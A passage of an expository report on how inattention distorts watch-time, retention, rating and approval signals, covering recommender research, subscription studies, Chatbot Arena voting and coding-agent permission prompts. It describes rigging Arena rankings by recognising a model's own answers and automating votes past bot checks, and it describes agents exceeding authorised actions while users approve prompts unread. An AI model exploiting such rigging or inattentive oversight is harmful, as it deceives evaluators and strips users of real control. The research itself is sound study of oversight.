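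An unattended play of the same video lasts the full 60 seconds. The formula gives 1.24, which D2Co caps at 1, the highest possible interest. The cap prevents a clip that repeats for an hour from scoring any higher. Unattended plays also fall into the upper hump, so large numbers of them distort the estimate of how long interested people watch.

The experiments used about 1.3 million views from Kuaishou and 7.3 million from WeChat's short-video feed. Each model's score was roughly the chance that it ranked an interesting video above an uninteresting one for the same user, so random guessing would score 0.5. On the Kuaishou data, one of the three base models scored 0.593 when trained on raw watch time, 0.628 when trained on the share of the video watched, and 0.656 when trained with the better version of D2Co.

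Zhao and colleagues had too little explicit feedback to establish which videos were interesting, so they counted a video as interesting if it played for more than 18 seconds, or to the end if it was shorter. A video playing on an unattended phone can also meet this standard. The results therefore show that D2Co predicts longer viewing well, but they can't show that it separates interest from inattention.

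They also ran a seven-day A/B test in the video feed of Huawei's browser. Views that met a minimum viewing standard rose by 8.35% on average and the completion rate by 4.81%. The change in mean watch time was less stable, from −4.00% to +7.43% on different days. All these measures also came from behaviour in the app.

### Counterfactual watch time

A year later, the same group took a different approach to duration bias in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2024). They argue that a completed play doesn't show how interested the user was. If two people finish a 30-second video, the log records 30 seconds for both, even if one had seen enough and the other would have watched for five minutes. Counterfactual watch time is how long each would have watched if the video had been long enough.

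They support this with the Kuaishou and WeChat data, in which completed plays of longer videos were more likely to lead to a like or forward. If every completed play reflected the same interest, that likelihood should not depend on the length of the video.

Their model assumes that the enjoyment from each extra second falls as a video goes on, while the cost in time and effort stays constant. A rational user stops when the next second costs more than it is worth. With interest r between 0 and 1 and a cost of k per second, this gives

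counterfactual watch time = 1 / (−k log r) − 1

In training, the model treats the observed time as the counterfactual time if the user left early. If the video finished, the model treats the video's length as the minimum counterfactual time. Medical researchers use the same technique for patients who are still alive when a study ends.

With k set to 0.02 for illustration, finishing a 30-second video implies an interest of at least 0.20, and finishing a four-minute one implies at least 0.81. These bounds are reasonable if the viewer kept deciding to stay, but that assumption fails for a sleeping viewer, who isn't weighing whether to continue. The model would still assign a sleeper more interest for finishing a longer video.

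Zhao and colleagues also found that watch time sometimes exceeded the length of the video, more often for short videos, and they take this as a sign that users wanted more. An unattended phone would produce a similar pattern in an app that repeats a clip until someone swipes. In two minutes, it would play a ten-second clip twelve times and a one-minute clip twice. The likes are better evidence because someone had to press a button.

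The new model did well in the tests, but the comparison with D2Co suggests that a method's ranking depends heavily on how interest is defined. On the WeChat data, with the simplest base model, the new method scored 0.703 and D2Co scored 0.573, below the 0.639 of a model that predicted raw watch time. In the 2023 paper, D2Co had beaten the other methods on WeChat data with the same base model. In 2024 the group used a different threshold for interest, the 70th percentile of watch time, and a score that doesn't compare videos separately for each user. With another base model in the 2024 tests, the new method and D2Co scored almost the same, 0.707 and 0.702. If rankings can change this much, tests against labels made from watch time are weak evidence about which method finds what people like.

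In a one-week A/B test on a commercial platform, the new model increased mean watch time by 2.9%. Zhao and colleagues describe higher watch time as the main target for short-video recommendation, so the model succeeded by that standard, but it would also have succeeded if the increase had come from videos playing unattended.

### Repeated listens and uncertain predictions

Hu and colleagues assumed that repeated viewing makes a preference more certain. Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), researchers at the music service Deezer, challenged this for songs in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*. They point out that people often need several listens before they like a song and may later tire of it. They also mention that someone may leave a session open "while doing something else".

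They studied about 11 million interactions between 40,600 users and 12,500 tracks. An interaction counted as a listen if the track played for at least 30 seconds and as a skip otherwise. They grouped interactions by how many times the user had already played the track and the time since the last play, then estimated the probability of a listen in each group.

The estimate starts from a weak assumption about that probability, in the form of a Beta distribution, and updates it with the data. Starting from Beta(1, 1), which treats every probability as equally likely, nine listens and one skip give Beta(10, 2), with an average of 0.83. Ninety listens and ten skips give Beta(91, 11), with an average of 0.89 and a much narrower spread. The spread shows how far to trust the estimate. A probability near 0.5 means behaviour in that group is close to random, however much data there is.

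According to Deezer's own summary of the work, the chance of a listen rises until about ten plays and then slowly falls. People are also very likely to replay a song after about a day. A ninth play one day after the eighth is therefore a much more reliable signal than a fortieth play after a long gap. Giving more weight to the more reliable interactions improved recommendations on two datasets.

This is a good correction for changing tastes, but it could overrate tracks that people regularly sleep through. Suppose someone plays the same rain playlist every night and never skips. Each track returns at one-day intervals, so by around the ninth night they all have the pattern that the method treats as most reliable. That is fair for the opening track, which she keeps choosing, but the tenth track has the same pattern even if she has never been awake to hear it.

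Another group at Deezer filtered out some passive listening before training. *Beyond the past* (2025) used nearly 900 million listening events from more than 4 million users and kept only songs that users had selected, because songs from algorithmic suggestions "may involve more passive engagement". The filter would remove much of what autoplay adds after a listener falls asleep, but it would also remove suggested songs that people enjoyed. A selected song can also still play when nobody is in the room. The filter requires a record of how each play began, which the Last.fm data lack.

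The Kuaishou system that Wu and colleagues describe comes closest to addressing unattended play directly. They list "leaving the device unattended" among the sources of noise in watch time, along with faulty devices and delayed data. Their method adds a second output to the watch-time predictor. This output uses information about the user, the video and the context, such as the device, to estimate how confident the system should be.

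During training, the system blends its prediction p with the correct answer y according to its confidence c:

blended prediction = c × p + (1 − c) × y

In the simpler of the two versions, this multiplies each example's influence on the predictor by c², so an example with a confidence of 0.5 has a quarter of the influence it would have at full confidence. To stop the system from eliminating its errors by setting c to zero and copying the answer every time, Wu and colleagues added a penalty for low confidence. The best strength of this penalty varied. Confidence settled at around 0.5 in one version and rose to 1 in the other, where the system no longer discounted anything.

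The deployed version increased watch time by about 0.3% in a five-day A/B test on 20% of traffic. Likes, follows and comments changed too little to be statistically significant. The main measure of success was watch time, which would include any unattended minutes that the method failed to discount.

The method reduces the influence of situations in which watch time is hard to predict, which should help with one-off interruptions. But watch time from habitual sleep may be easy to predict. If an account plays ocean sounds until 6 am every night, the system can learn to forecast the full eight hours with high confidence, so those hours keep their influence on the model.

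### When two viewers leave the same log

Suppose two neighbours start the same drama series at the same time. One watches five episodes without touching the remote, and the other falls asleep during the first. If both televisions stop at the same time, the two logs can be identical, so any label calculated from the logs alone must be the same for both viewers.

Viewing history can help a little, but it can't establish whether someone was asleep on a particular night. If the neighbour goes back to the second episode the next evening, a service could reasonably suspect that she had slept, but she might also be rewatching it.

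If a service knew that viewers slept through 60% of fifth episodes at that hour, it could give each such session 40% of its normal weight. The total might then be about right, but the service would give the nurse's session too little weight and her neighbour's too much. It would also need to get the 60% figure from evidence outside the playback log, such as an answered prompt or a sensor in the room.

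## Retention when staying requires no decision

A playback log can't distinguish a viewer who watched five episodes from one who slept through four of them, but what they do over the next few weeks might. A viewer who liked the series will probably come back for more or keep paying, so companies tend to trust retention more than minutes watched. However, viewers have to act to return, while subscriptions usually renew automatically. Inattention can therefore make return visits understate how much viewers liked what they watched, and renewals overstate it.

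### How companies measure it

Free services often count daily active users, the people who open the app on a given day. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to two versions of the product and compares the average daily count in each group. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, agreed on at a workshop about such tests. The standard problem it considers is how to use a week of data on clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a new ranking will affect daily active users in six months.

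Subscription services measure retention by counting who is still a member. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, describe tests that ran for two to six months and compared the share of members remaining in each group. Netflix would need about two million members in each group to trust a difference between 50.05% retention with the new version and 49.95% with the old. With retention near 50%, chance alone typically moves the gap between two groups of n members by √(0.5/n), which is 0.05 percentage points when n is two million. Statisticians usually want a gap about twice that size.

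Netflix accepted this because its revenue then came entirely from monthly fees. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also argued that, since cancelling was very simple, maximising revenue was "fairly equivalent" to maximising what members got from the service. This is a good argument for members who think about their subscription, but easy cancellation makes no difference to someone who has forgotten she is paying.

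There is also evidence that a change can increase activity in the short term but reduce it later. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bing deliberately made its search results worse. People put more effort into rewording their searches, which looks like engagement, but they gradually came back less often. Facebook removed some of its penalties on clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, who were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. The experts thought such reversals were rare overall, but more common when a change affects the quality of content.

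But retention is slow to measure. Many tests last two weeks or less, and about half of monthly subscribers won't reach a renewal date in that time. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size.

### What happens when the card expires

Researchers can't ask a forgetful subscriber whether she still wants a service without reminding her that she has it. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses a reminder that comes for an unrelated reason, the replacement of an expired or lost payment card. Doing nothing normally renews a subscription, but after her card is replaced, the subscriber usually has to give the service her new details to keep it, so staying briefly requires a decision.

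The researchers used transactions from a large American card network between 2017 and 2021 to study ten popular services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. Their final sample had about 635,000 subscriptions on cards that the bank replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. In an ordinary month, the share of original subscribers still paying fell by 2 percentage points. Around a card replacement, it fell by 8 points a month for two months. The true drop is probably sharper, because they couldn't date each replacement exactly.

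Grocery and petrol spending on the replaced cards returned fully to its earlier level, which makes a general switch to other cards unlikely.

To estimate how much revenue depended on inattention, Einav and colleagues built a model in which the value of the service to each subscriber drifts from month to month. She cancels only if that value is below the price and she is attentive. She is attentive with probability λ in most months, and always in the month after her card is replaced. If λ is low, the retention curve is nearly flat until the card changes and then drops sharply, whereas a high λ gives a steady decline with a small step. The researchers chose the λ that best reproduced each service's curve.

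The average λ was 0.18, with a range of 0.05 to 0.50 across the services. At that average, a typical subscriber considered cancelling about once every five or six months. Compared with a simulation in which the same subscribers were fully attentive, inattention raised revenue by 14% to 230%, depending on the service, and by 87% on average. It accounted for 12% to 70% of a service's revenue, and about 42% on average.

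These estimates depend on inattention being the cause. Einav and colleagues also tried a model in which subscribers think about the service every month but find cancelling and entering a new card equally a nuisance. It fitted half the services as well as the inattention model did and the others slightly worse, and it implied an even larger effect on revenue, 120%. The researchers think inattention matters more, but call the evidence for this circumstantial.

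If hassle is the cause, some of those who left when their card changed still liked the service but didn't bother to enter the new card number. About a fifth of the accounts that lapsed for two months or more came back within the 25-month study window, so leaving did not always mean that a subscriber no longer wanted the service. On the other hand, some services can update card details automatically, which would keep forgetful subscribers paying after the card was replaced, so the jump in departures would understate inattention.

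The study also makes Netflix's old figures harder to interpret. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported that Netflix lost a low single-digit percentage of subscribers a month, and that much of this loss came from failed payments rather than decisions to cancel. But a failed payment may make a subscriber decide whether to stay for the first time in months, and some of those who let the plan lapse had probably stopped wanting it long before.

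### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people sign up for a service they want. Each month, 5% of those who still want it permanently stop wanting it. Each person who no longer wants the service has an 18% chance of thinking about it in any month, and cancels the first time they do.

In the first month, 50 people stop wanting the service. Nine of them think about it and cancel, and the other 41 keep paying. The company now has 991 subscribers, of whom 950 want the service. After a year it has 682, of whom 540 want it. The company would report that 68% of its original subscribers had stayed and that 96% of the previous month's subscribers had renewed, but about one in five of those remaining would leave if they thought about it.

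The next table changes only how often people think about the subscription.

| Monthly chance of thinking about it | Want the service after a year | Still subscribed after a year | Subscribers who don't want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 54% | 57% | 5% |
| 18% | 54% | 68% | 21% |
| 5% | 54% | 86% | 38% |

A company could therefore raise one-year retention from 57% to 86% without making anybody like the service more, for example by no longer sending receipts or by moving from monthly to annual billing. The same arithmetic applies to any plan that renews automatically, including a chatbot subscription.

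Inattention also makes real improvements harder to detect. Suppose a better recommender reduces the share of people who lose interest each month from 5% to 4%. After two months, the share who want the service is 1.9 points higher. If people think about their subscription 18% of the time, measured retention is only 0.5 points higher, and the company would need about four times as many people in its test to detect the improvement. This may partly explain why retention moves so little in Netflix's tests, although a service that most people are happy with would also show small differences.

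### When people expect to forget

The card study began with people who had already subscribed. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, studied the decision to sign up. Between May and August 2018, a large European newspaper offered trial subscriptions to about 1.4 million readers who had reached its paywall. It assigned each reader at random to one of eight offers, which combined three features:

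- The subscription renewed automatically after the trial, or ended unless the reader renewed it.
- The trial lasted two weeks or four.
- The trial was free or cost €0.99.

After the trial, every reader faced the same prices. To cancel, readers had to phone, write a letter, email or send a message through the website. The researchers left one of the eight groups out of the main analysis because a technical error had let those readers sign up without payment details. They tracked subscriptions for 20 months after the trial and counted any subscription to the newspaper, not just the one on offer.

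| Outcome | Effect of offering automatic renewal |
|---|---|
| Readers who subscribed during the trial period | 35% fewer |
| Days subscribed in the first months after the trial | 20% to 38% more |
| Readers who subscribed at any time in the 20 months after the trial | 7% fewer |
| Readers who subscribed at any time, including the trial period | 23% fewer |

Many readers apparently saw the risk and declined the offer. Changing the price or length of the trial produced no such pattern of fewer subscriptions, then more, then fewer again.

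More than half of the people whose subscriptions had renewed automatically didn't visit the newspaper's website at all after the trial. This group as a whole viewed an average of 62% fewer pages than people who had chosen to renew. The visit data covered only about two weeks after the trial, so some of the absent subscribers may have come back later, but people who had chosen to renew did read the paper during the same two weeks.

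Among people who took the trial, conversion to a paid subscription was 13 times as high under automatic renewal. This comparison is misleading because automatic renewal kept many people from signing up, and because readers on the other contract often subscribed again later under a different plan. Automatic renewal still brought in about 2.5 cents more per reader, though the difference was no longer statistically significant by month 16.

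Miller and colleagues estimate that about 46% of readers were prone to inaction, and that these readers had an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer wanted. That is close to the 82% chance that the average subscriber in the card study didn't think about the subscription, although the two figures describe different groups. Roughly nine in ten of the readers prone to inaction knew this about themselves. Those who didn't know were up to five times as common among people who accepted automatic renewal as among readers in general. So the newspaper would have measured retention on a group with unusually many people who don't notice what they are paying for.

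The experiment covered one newspaper with a fairly awkward cancellation process, and only about 6,000 of the readers ever subscribed. People may be less wary of a cheap streaming plan. The card study took the initial subscribers as given, so its revenue estimates would be smaller if customers of the services it covered were as cautious as the newspaper's readers.

Einav and colleagues calculate that making subscribers choose whether to renew every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue from inattention. A company that only wanted to know how many members valued its service could email a random sample of them and require the same choice. It would lose some revenue and a few contented members who ignored the email, but it would get a much better estimate than its renewal rate.

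### Return visits as evidence of value

Return visits avoid most of these problems because somebody has to open the app. They also come after the session ends, when the pull of a cliffhanger or a promising thumbnail has had time to fade. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) builds a recommender around this idea. The name comes from a psychological theory that divides thinking into a fast, impulsive System 1 and a slower System 2 that serves long-term goals. The paper assumes that both systems can bring a user back, but that the effect of an impulsive session wears off sooner.

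Their model is a Hawkes process, which statisticians also use for earthquakes, where one event makes others more likely for a while. The expected rate of visits at any moment is

μ + the sum over past visits of (a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway, and s is the time since a past visit. A session triggers a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through usefulness. β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the impulsive and useful effects fade, and β₁ must be larger than β₂. In most simulations β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, so after one unit of time the impulsive effect had fallen to 2% of its starting strength and the useful one to 37%.

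Suppose a user watches celebrity gossip on some days and skiing lessons on others. If gossip tends to bring her back the same evening and lessons over the following weeks, the model gives gossip a high a₁ and lessons a high a₂. It can then recommend more lessons, even if she spends longer watching gossip.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, both sets of tastes can be inferred from enough visits. They then simulated users whose behavior matched the model exactly. Recommendations based on estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible score. Those based on both tastes combined, as a stand-in for engagement, scored about half as much once the two tastes conflicted even slightly. When both effects faded at the same speed, the method could hardly distinguish them. These results show that the mathematics works, but not that real people's impulses fade faster than their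 appreciation.

A person may open a video app on the bus every morning for years from habit, without getting much out of it. If she would do this whatever the app showed her, the habit raises μ and doesn't distort the comparison between gossip and skiing. But if one kind of content created the habit, its effect lasts, and the model will count that content as useful. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction.

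Notifications can also bring people back. Sigerson and colleagues report that Pinterest tested badging, which prompts users to open the app, for more than a year. Badging raised daily active users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later, so a reminder can have a lasting effect even if the content doesn't improve. One expert at the workshop warned that a team could exploit a measure of activity on day seven by sending a notification every seven days. Yet when Facebook sent only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the comparison group after a year. People may eventually tire of irrelevant notifications, which is a reason to run such tests for a long time.

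A lack of alternatives distorts retention most when comparing services. Someone whose whole family uses one messaging app will open it daily even if it is bad, and a better app that her family doesn't use will look worse on retention. Comparisons within a single app are distorted less, because the lack of alternatives affects return visits after every kind of session.

Unattended play also causes errors in this model, which represents each session as the average of its items and attributes the listener's return to that average. If a listener chooses a rain recording, falls asleep and leaves autoplay to run four other tracks, four-fifths of the credit for her return the next night goes to tracks she never heard. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that weighting the average by engagement might work better. Weighting by minutes played could increase the error, but weighting by what the listener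 chose would largely remove it.

### Short-term stand-ins for long-term satisfaction

When a member stays for another month, Netflix can't tell from that alone which of the dozens of titles it recommended deserves the credit. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) say in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* that retention is the outcome the company ultimately wants to improve, but that optimising for it alone is impractical. They instead train the recommender on a proxy reward, a score based on what a member does with each recommended title. A simple version might combine whether the member played the title, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up.

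The engineers propose a score, train a recommender on it and run an A/B test to see whether longer-term measures improve. Sometimes a new model scores higher but does no better in the test, or does worse. Pan and colleagues usually take this to mean that the score doesn't match long-term satisfaction closely enough, and they revise it. Most of the watch-time methods in the previous section had no comparable check.

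Another Netflix study, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), used the first 14 days of a measure to predict results on the same measure at day 63. The predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. However, a method that always predicted no clear effect would also agree often if most changes had none. Of the changes that had clearly worked by day 63, the early predictions correctly identified between 65% and 79%.

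Other Netflix researchers used the company's past experiments to look for better proxies. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes using 123 earlier tests to justify a new proxy, which Netflix had since calculated for 257 tests. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) proposes combining the proxy with the north star metric, giving the north star more weight in large experiments and the proxy more weight when it has a good record.

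Learning a stand-in from ordinary logs is riskier. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt observed that members who watch more are also more likely to stay, but Sigerson and colleagues point out that people with more free time will do both. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, a Google study, reduced this problem by comparing users who initially visited equally often and looking for behaviour that predicted more frequent visits five months later. Those users can still differ in other ways, such as having a new job with a long commute.

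All these methods take the long-term outcome as given. If some members stay because they have forgotten about the subscription, a proxy that predicts retention perfectly will also predict their forgetting. Inattention can also affect the proxy directly. Under autoplay, a sleeping viewer can finish half a season, and finishing is one of the actions in Netflix's example. A thumbs-up is less likely to reflect inattention, but it is often missing, so Netflix predicts it from other behaviour, which can include how the title played. If the predictor treats a series that ran all night like one that somebody couldn't stop watching, Netflix may base recommendations on a predicted thumbs-up for a series the viewer slept through.

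## Approval given without reading or watching

Pressing a thumbs-up button takes much less effort than reading a page of text, and the service records the same approval from someone who skipped the text. A real thumbs-up seems more reliable than one predicted from playback because somebody had to press the button, but it doesn't show that they read the text.

People also click for reasons unrelated to the content. A paid rater clicks to finish the task and collect the fee, and a programmer clicks to let a paused coding agent continue. Users gain nothing by giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up, so more of those clicks may reflect a real opinion of the answer. But a user can form that opinion after reading only the first paragraph, in which case her thumbs-up is evidence that she liked the opening, not that the last paragraph is correct.

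### How raters read what they rate

For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded what people looked at while they judged chatbot answers. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker chose a topic from a list of Wikipedia titles and asked at least three questions about it. In 695 tasks, two chatbots answered side by side and the worker said which answer was better. In the other 641, one chatbot answered and the worker compared each answer with the previous one.

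About ten times a second, the website logged the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate which character she was looking at. The dataset covers 1,336 interactions with 59 workers.

On average, workers paid most attention to the early part of an answer. In the right-hand answer they concentrated on the opening words, and in the left-hand one on the end of the first line and the start of the next few. They also read the left-hand answer faster. When an answer was short, they reached the end quickly and reread it, but in long answers they spent more of their time near the beginning. Individuals varied widely. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back over earlier text, and some barely read the answer at all.

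A rater's approval of a long answer may be based mostly on its beginning. If the answer recommends a sensible treatment at the top and a dangerous dose at the bottom, a rater who stops reading halfway will approve both.

The researchers checked how much of each worker's gaze fell inside the answer boxes and what share of the text she had viewed. Of 83 workers, 39 fell below at least one of the two thresholds. This doesn't prove that all 39 were careless, since a poor webcam could have the same effect. The researchers then read the workers' summaries of their conversations and removed 24 workers whose summaries were weak or non-committal. Those 24 made up 29% of the workers but had done only 9.4% of the tasks, so they had mostly done few tasks each.

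Chang and colleagues also tried to predict which of two chatbot answers a worker would prefer. The chatbots were all good enough that obvious errors were rare. Models given only the question and the answers were right about 55% of the time, little better than chance. A model that also used mouse and gaze records was right 64% of the time. Mouse movements helped more than gaze, especially for long answers, which workers had to scroll through.

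Workers were more likely to prefer an answer the further they read in it, although this effect levelled off. The researchers explain this by saying that people finish answers they like. Some workers may also have voted for an answer because it was the only one they had read. Both explanations fit the result because the model was predicting the vote itself. It can correctly predict the vote of a worker who reads only the left-hand answer and chooses it, however little thought she gave the choice.

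These workers had more reason to read than most people who rate chatbots. They were paid, they knew a camera was tracking their eyes, and the researchers admitted only workers with good records, at first those whom Amazon had designated as "masters" and later those with at least 10,000 approved tasks. The website also required at least 90 seconds of conversation, but three questions to two chatbots produce six answers, which leaves only 15 seconds per answer, including typing time. People using a chatbot at home have no minimum time and nobody checking, so they may well read less, although they are asking about things they want to know.

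### Votes from the public

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and presses a button to pick the better answer, declare a tie or reject both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which prevents people from voting by reputation but also gives them a reason to press any button just to see the names.

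Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how careless votes would affect the ranking. They used about 55,000 published votes on 64 models. Arena turned votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score, s, and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The researchers treated the published votes as genuine, replaced some of them with random votes and calculated the ranking again. They followed three models.

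| Model | Original rank | With 1% random votes | With 5% | With 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10% of the votes were random, two of the three models moved by five places, but in opposite directions. The larger Llama model had dropped two places at 5% before rising five at 10%. These shifts look like chance, because random votes mainly shrink the gaps between models. A model that wins 60% of its contests would win 59% if a tenth of the votes were decided by coin toss. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes, and when scores are close, a few votes can decide several places. The result is a good reason to distrust small differences in rank. It is weaker evidence about models with many more votes, and Arena had collected about two million votes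 by October 2024.

Dishonest votes do more damage because they all push the same way. When Zhao and colleagues assumed that 10% of votes came from someone promoting one of the three models, that model rose by at least four places. The names are hidden, but a developer can often recognise its own model's writing. The researchers' method checked whether each word was among those the model considered likely, and it recognised between 91% and 100% of the target model's answers. In October 2024 they also used a program to submit votes on the live site, and it got past the site's bot checks. (They voted "tie" each time to avoid distorting the ranking.)

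Nobody knew what share of real votes was careless, because no one had studied how ordinary visitors behaved. An unusual vote isn't good evidence of carelessness, because conscientious people also disagree a lot. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students who were keen to do the job well, gave them unlimited time and asked them to rate answers to open-ended questions. The students agreed little more than they would have by chance, and on some measures they agreed less than that. The researchers suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other people's, or asking voters to explain their choices.

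The meaning of even a careful vote may change over time. Many of the models on Arena are fixed versions that the public keeps judging for months, so changes in their results can't come from changes in the models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses these votes to argue that people's standards have risen. An answer that won approval a year ago might not win it today, and a product's approval rate might fall because the alternatives have improved, even if the product hasn't gotten worse.

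### Survey answers

A company that doubts its click data can ask people directly, but people also rush through surveys. To catch this, some researchers include attention checks, which are questions that tell respondents which answer to choose. Anyone who chooses another probably wasn't reading. Researchers also look for speeding, which means finishing faster than someone who read the questions plausibly could, and straight-lining, which means giving every item in a grid the same rating.

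These tests can produce very different estimates. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers who use AI coding agents and kept 203 of the 583 responses.

| Reason for exclusion | Responses excluded |
|---|---|
| Incomplete, duplicate, self-declared bot or otherwise ineligible | 95 |
| Failed an attention check | 27 |
| Finished too quickly | 251 |
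| Looked suspicious and failed a manual review | 7 |

Fewer than 5% of all submissions failed the attention checks, while the time limit removed 54% of the responses that had passed the earlier checks. In the pilot, the survey had taken a median of 24 minutes. When the researchers plotted completion times for people who had come through social media and referrals, they saw a fast group and a slow group, divided at about 13 minutes, and they dropped the fast group.

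All 251 fast responses came from social media and referrals, and none from Prolific, a paid research panel. The survey offered $6 for completing it, and an open link with a reward attracts automated responses and people who only want the money. Five submissions included a statement that the respondent was a bot or language model, and another included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". Software can also pass attention checks, as Wu and colleagues note, so a low failure rate does not guarantee that people read the questions.

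The 54% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people answer surveys carelessly. It mostly reflects how these respondents reached the survey, and some who finished quickly may have been honest people who read fast. Straight-lining is ambiguous too, since a person can have the same opinion of every item. The researchers flagged anyone who straight-lined four or more grids, but reviewed each case manually before excluding it.

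The design of a form can also create agreement. Gonçalves and Jagadish (2016), in *Bsmooth*, paid online workers to say what a search term referred to, such as whether "tom hanks" was a person, a character or a film title. Ten workers judged each of 62 terms. In one version of the form, workers chose an answer themselves. In the other, the form had already selected the system's best guess, which was right about 60% of the time.

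The researchers measured how widely the answers were spread, on a scale from 0% for unanimity to 100% for an even split among all the options. The average was 48% when workers had to choose an answer and 20% when one was already selected. Part of the difference came from the first version letting workers tick several options. But the operators of a service who saw only the second set of answers would think that people agreed strongly, when some had just left the preselected answer unchanged.

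The workers did not accept every guess. The system guessed that "tom hanks" was a character, and eight of the ten workers changed this to a person. Those eight corrections are much better evidence than eight untouched defaults would have been, because each worker had to notice the error.

### Permission prompts

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It may ask for permission before doing something that could cause harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected the agent's plans much more often, 39% of the time.

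Many people arrange not to be asked for approval. In June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and some of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed around 750 sessions.

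Developers' own accounts fit these figures. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the share who read carefully is probably below 48%. One interviewee complained that reading every request defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

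Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance. A command can delete a database or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code the developer later inspects.

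Even a careful reader would learn very little from some prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

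### Why people stop reading warnings

Habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated, can happen quickly. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of the research, describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds after three exposures.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, asked participants to download and rank unfamiliar phone apps every weekday for three weeks, and told them to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos. The 102 people in the analysis saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average. At the start they refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in colour, layout or animation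 refused 76%.

Participants' attention partly recovered after a day without warnings. A developer using a coding agent may not get such a break, and can see more prompts in an hour than these participants saw in a day.

Still, people do not ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. Most people rarely see these warnings, which block the site they wanted to visit. That may be why the warnings hold their attention better than a prompt that appears all day.

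The most direct way to test whether people read permission prompts is to plant a dangerous one. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain this decline, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start.

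Anthropic had an interest in this comparison because it published the result while announcing that an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most of the prompts. The testers were also working in a test environment, where none of their own projects were at risk. People protecting their own files might do better, but they would have to do much better for the prompts to be a reliable safeguard.

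People did better in a smaller experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the simulated-day experiment, took participants through 18 actions by an agent, seven of which went beyond what the user had authorised. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. One likely reason is that more than a third of the requests were bad, so a person reading them would soon find one, whereas Anthropic's testers had seen only harmless prompts before the dangerous one. The tasks also differed in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

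### What one approval can tell you

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a proposal was good, and knows that the user approved it. Bayes' rule gives

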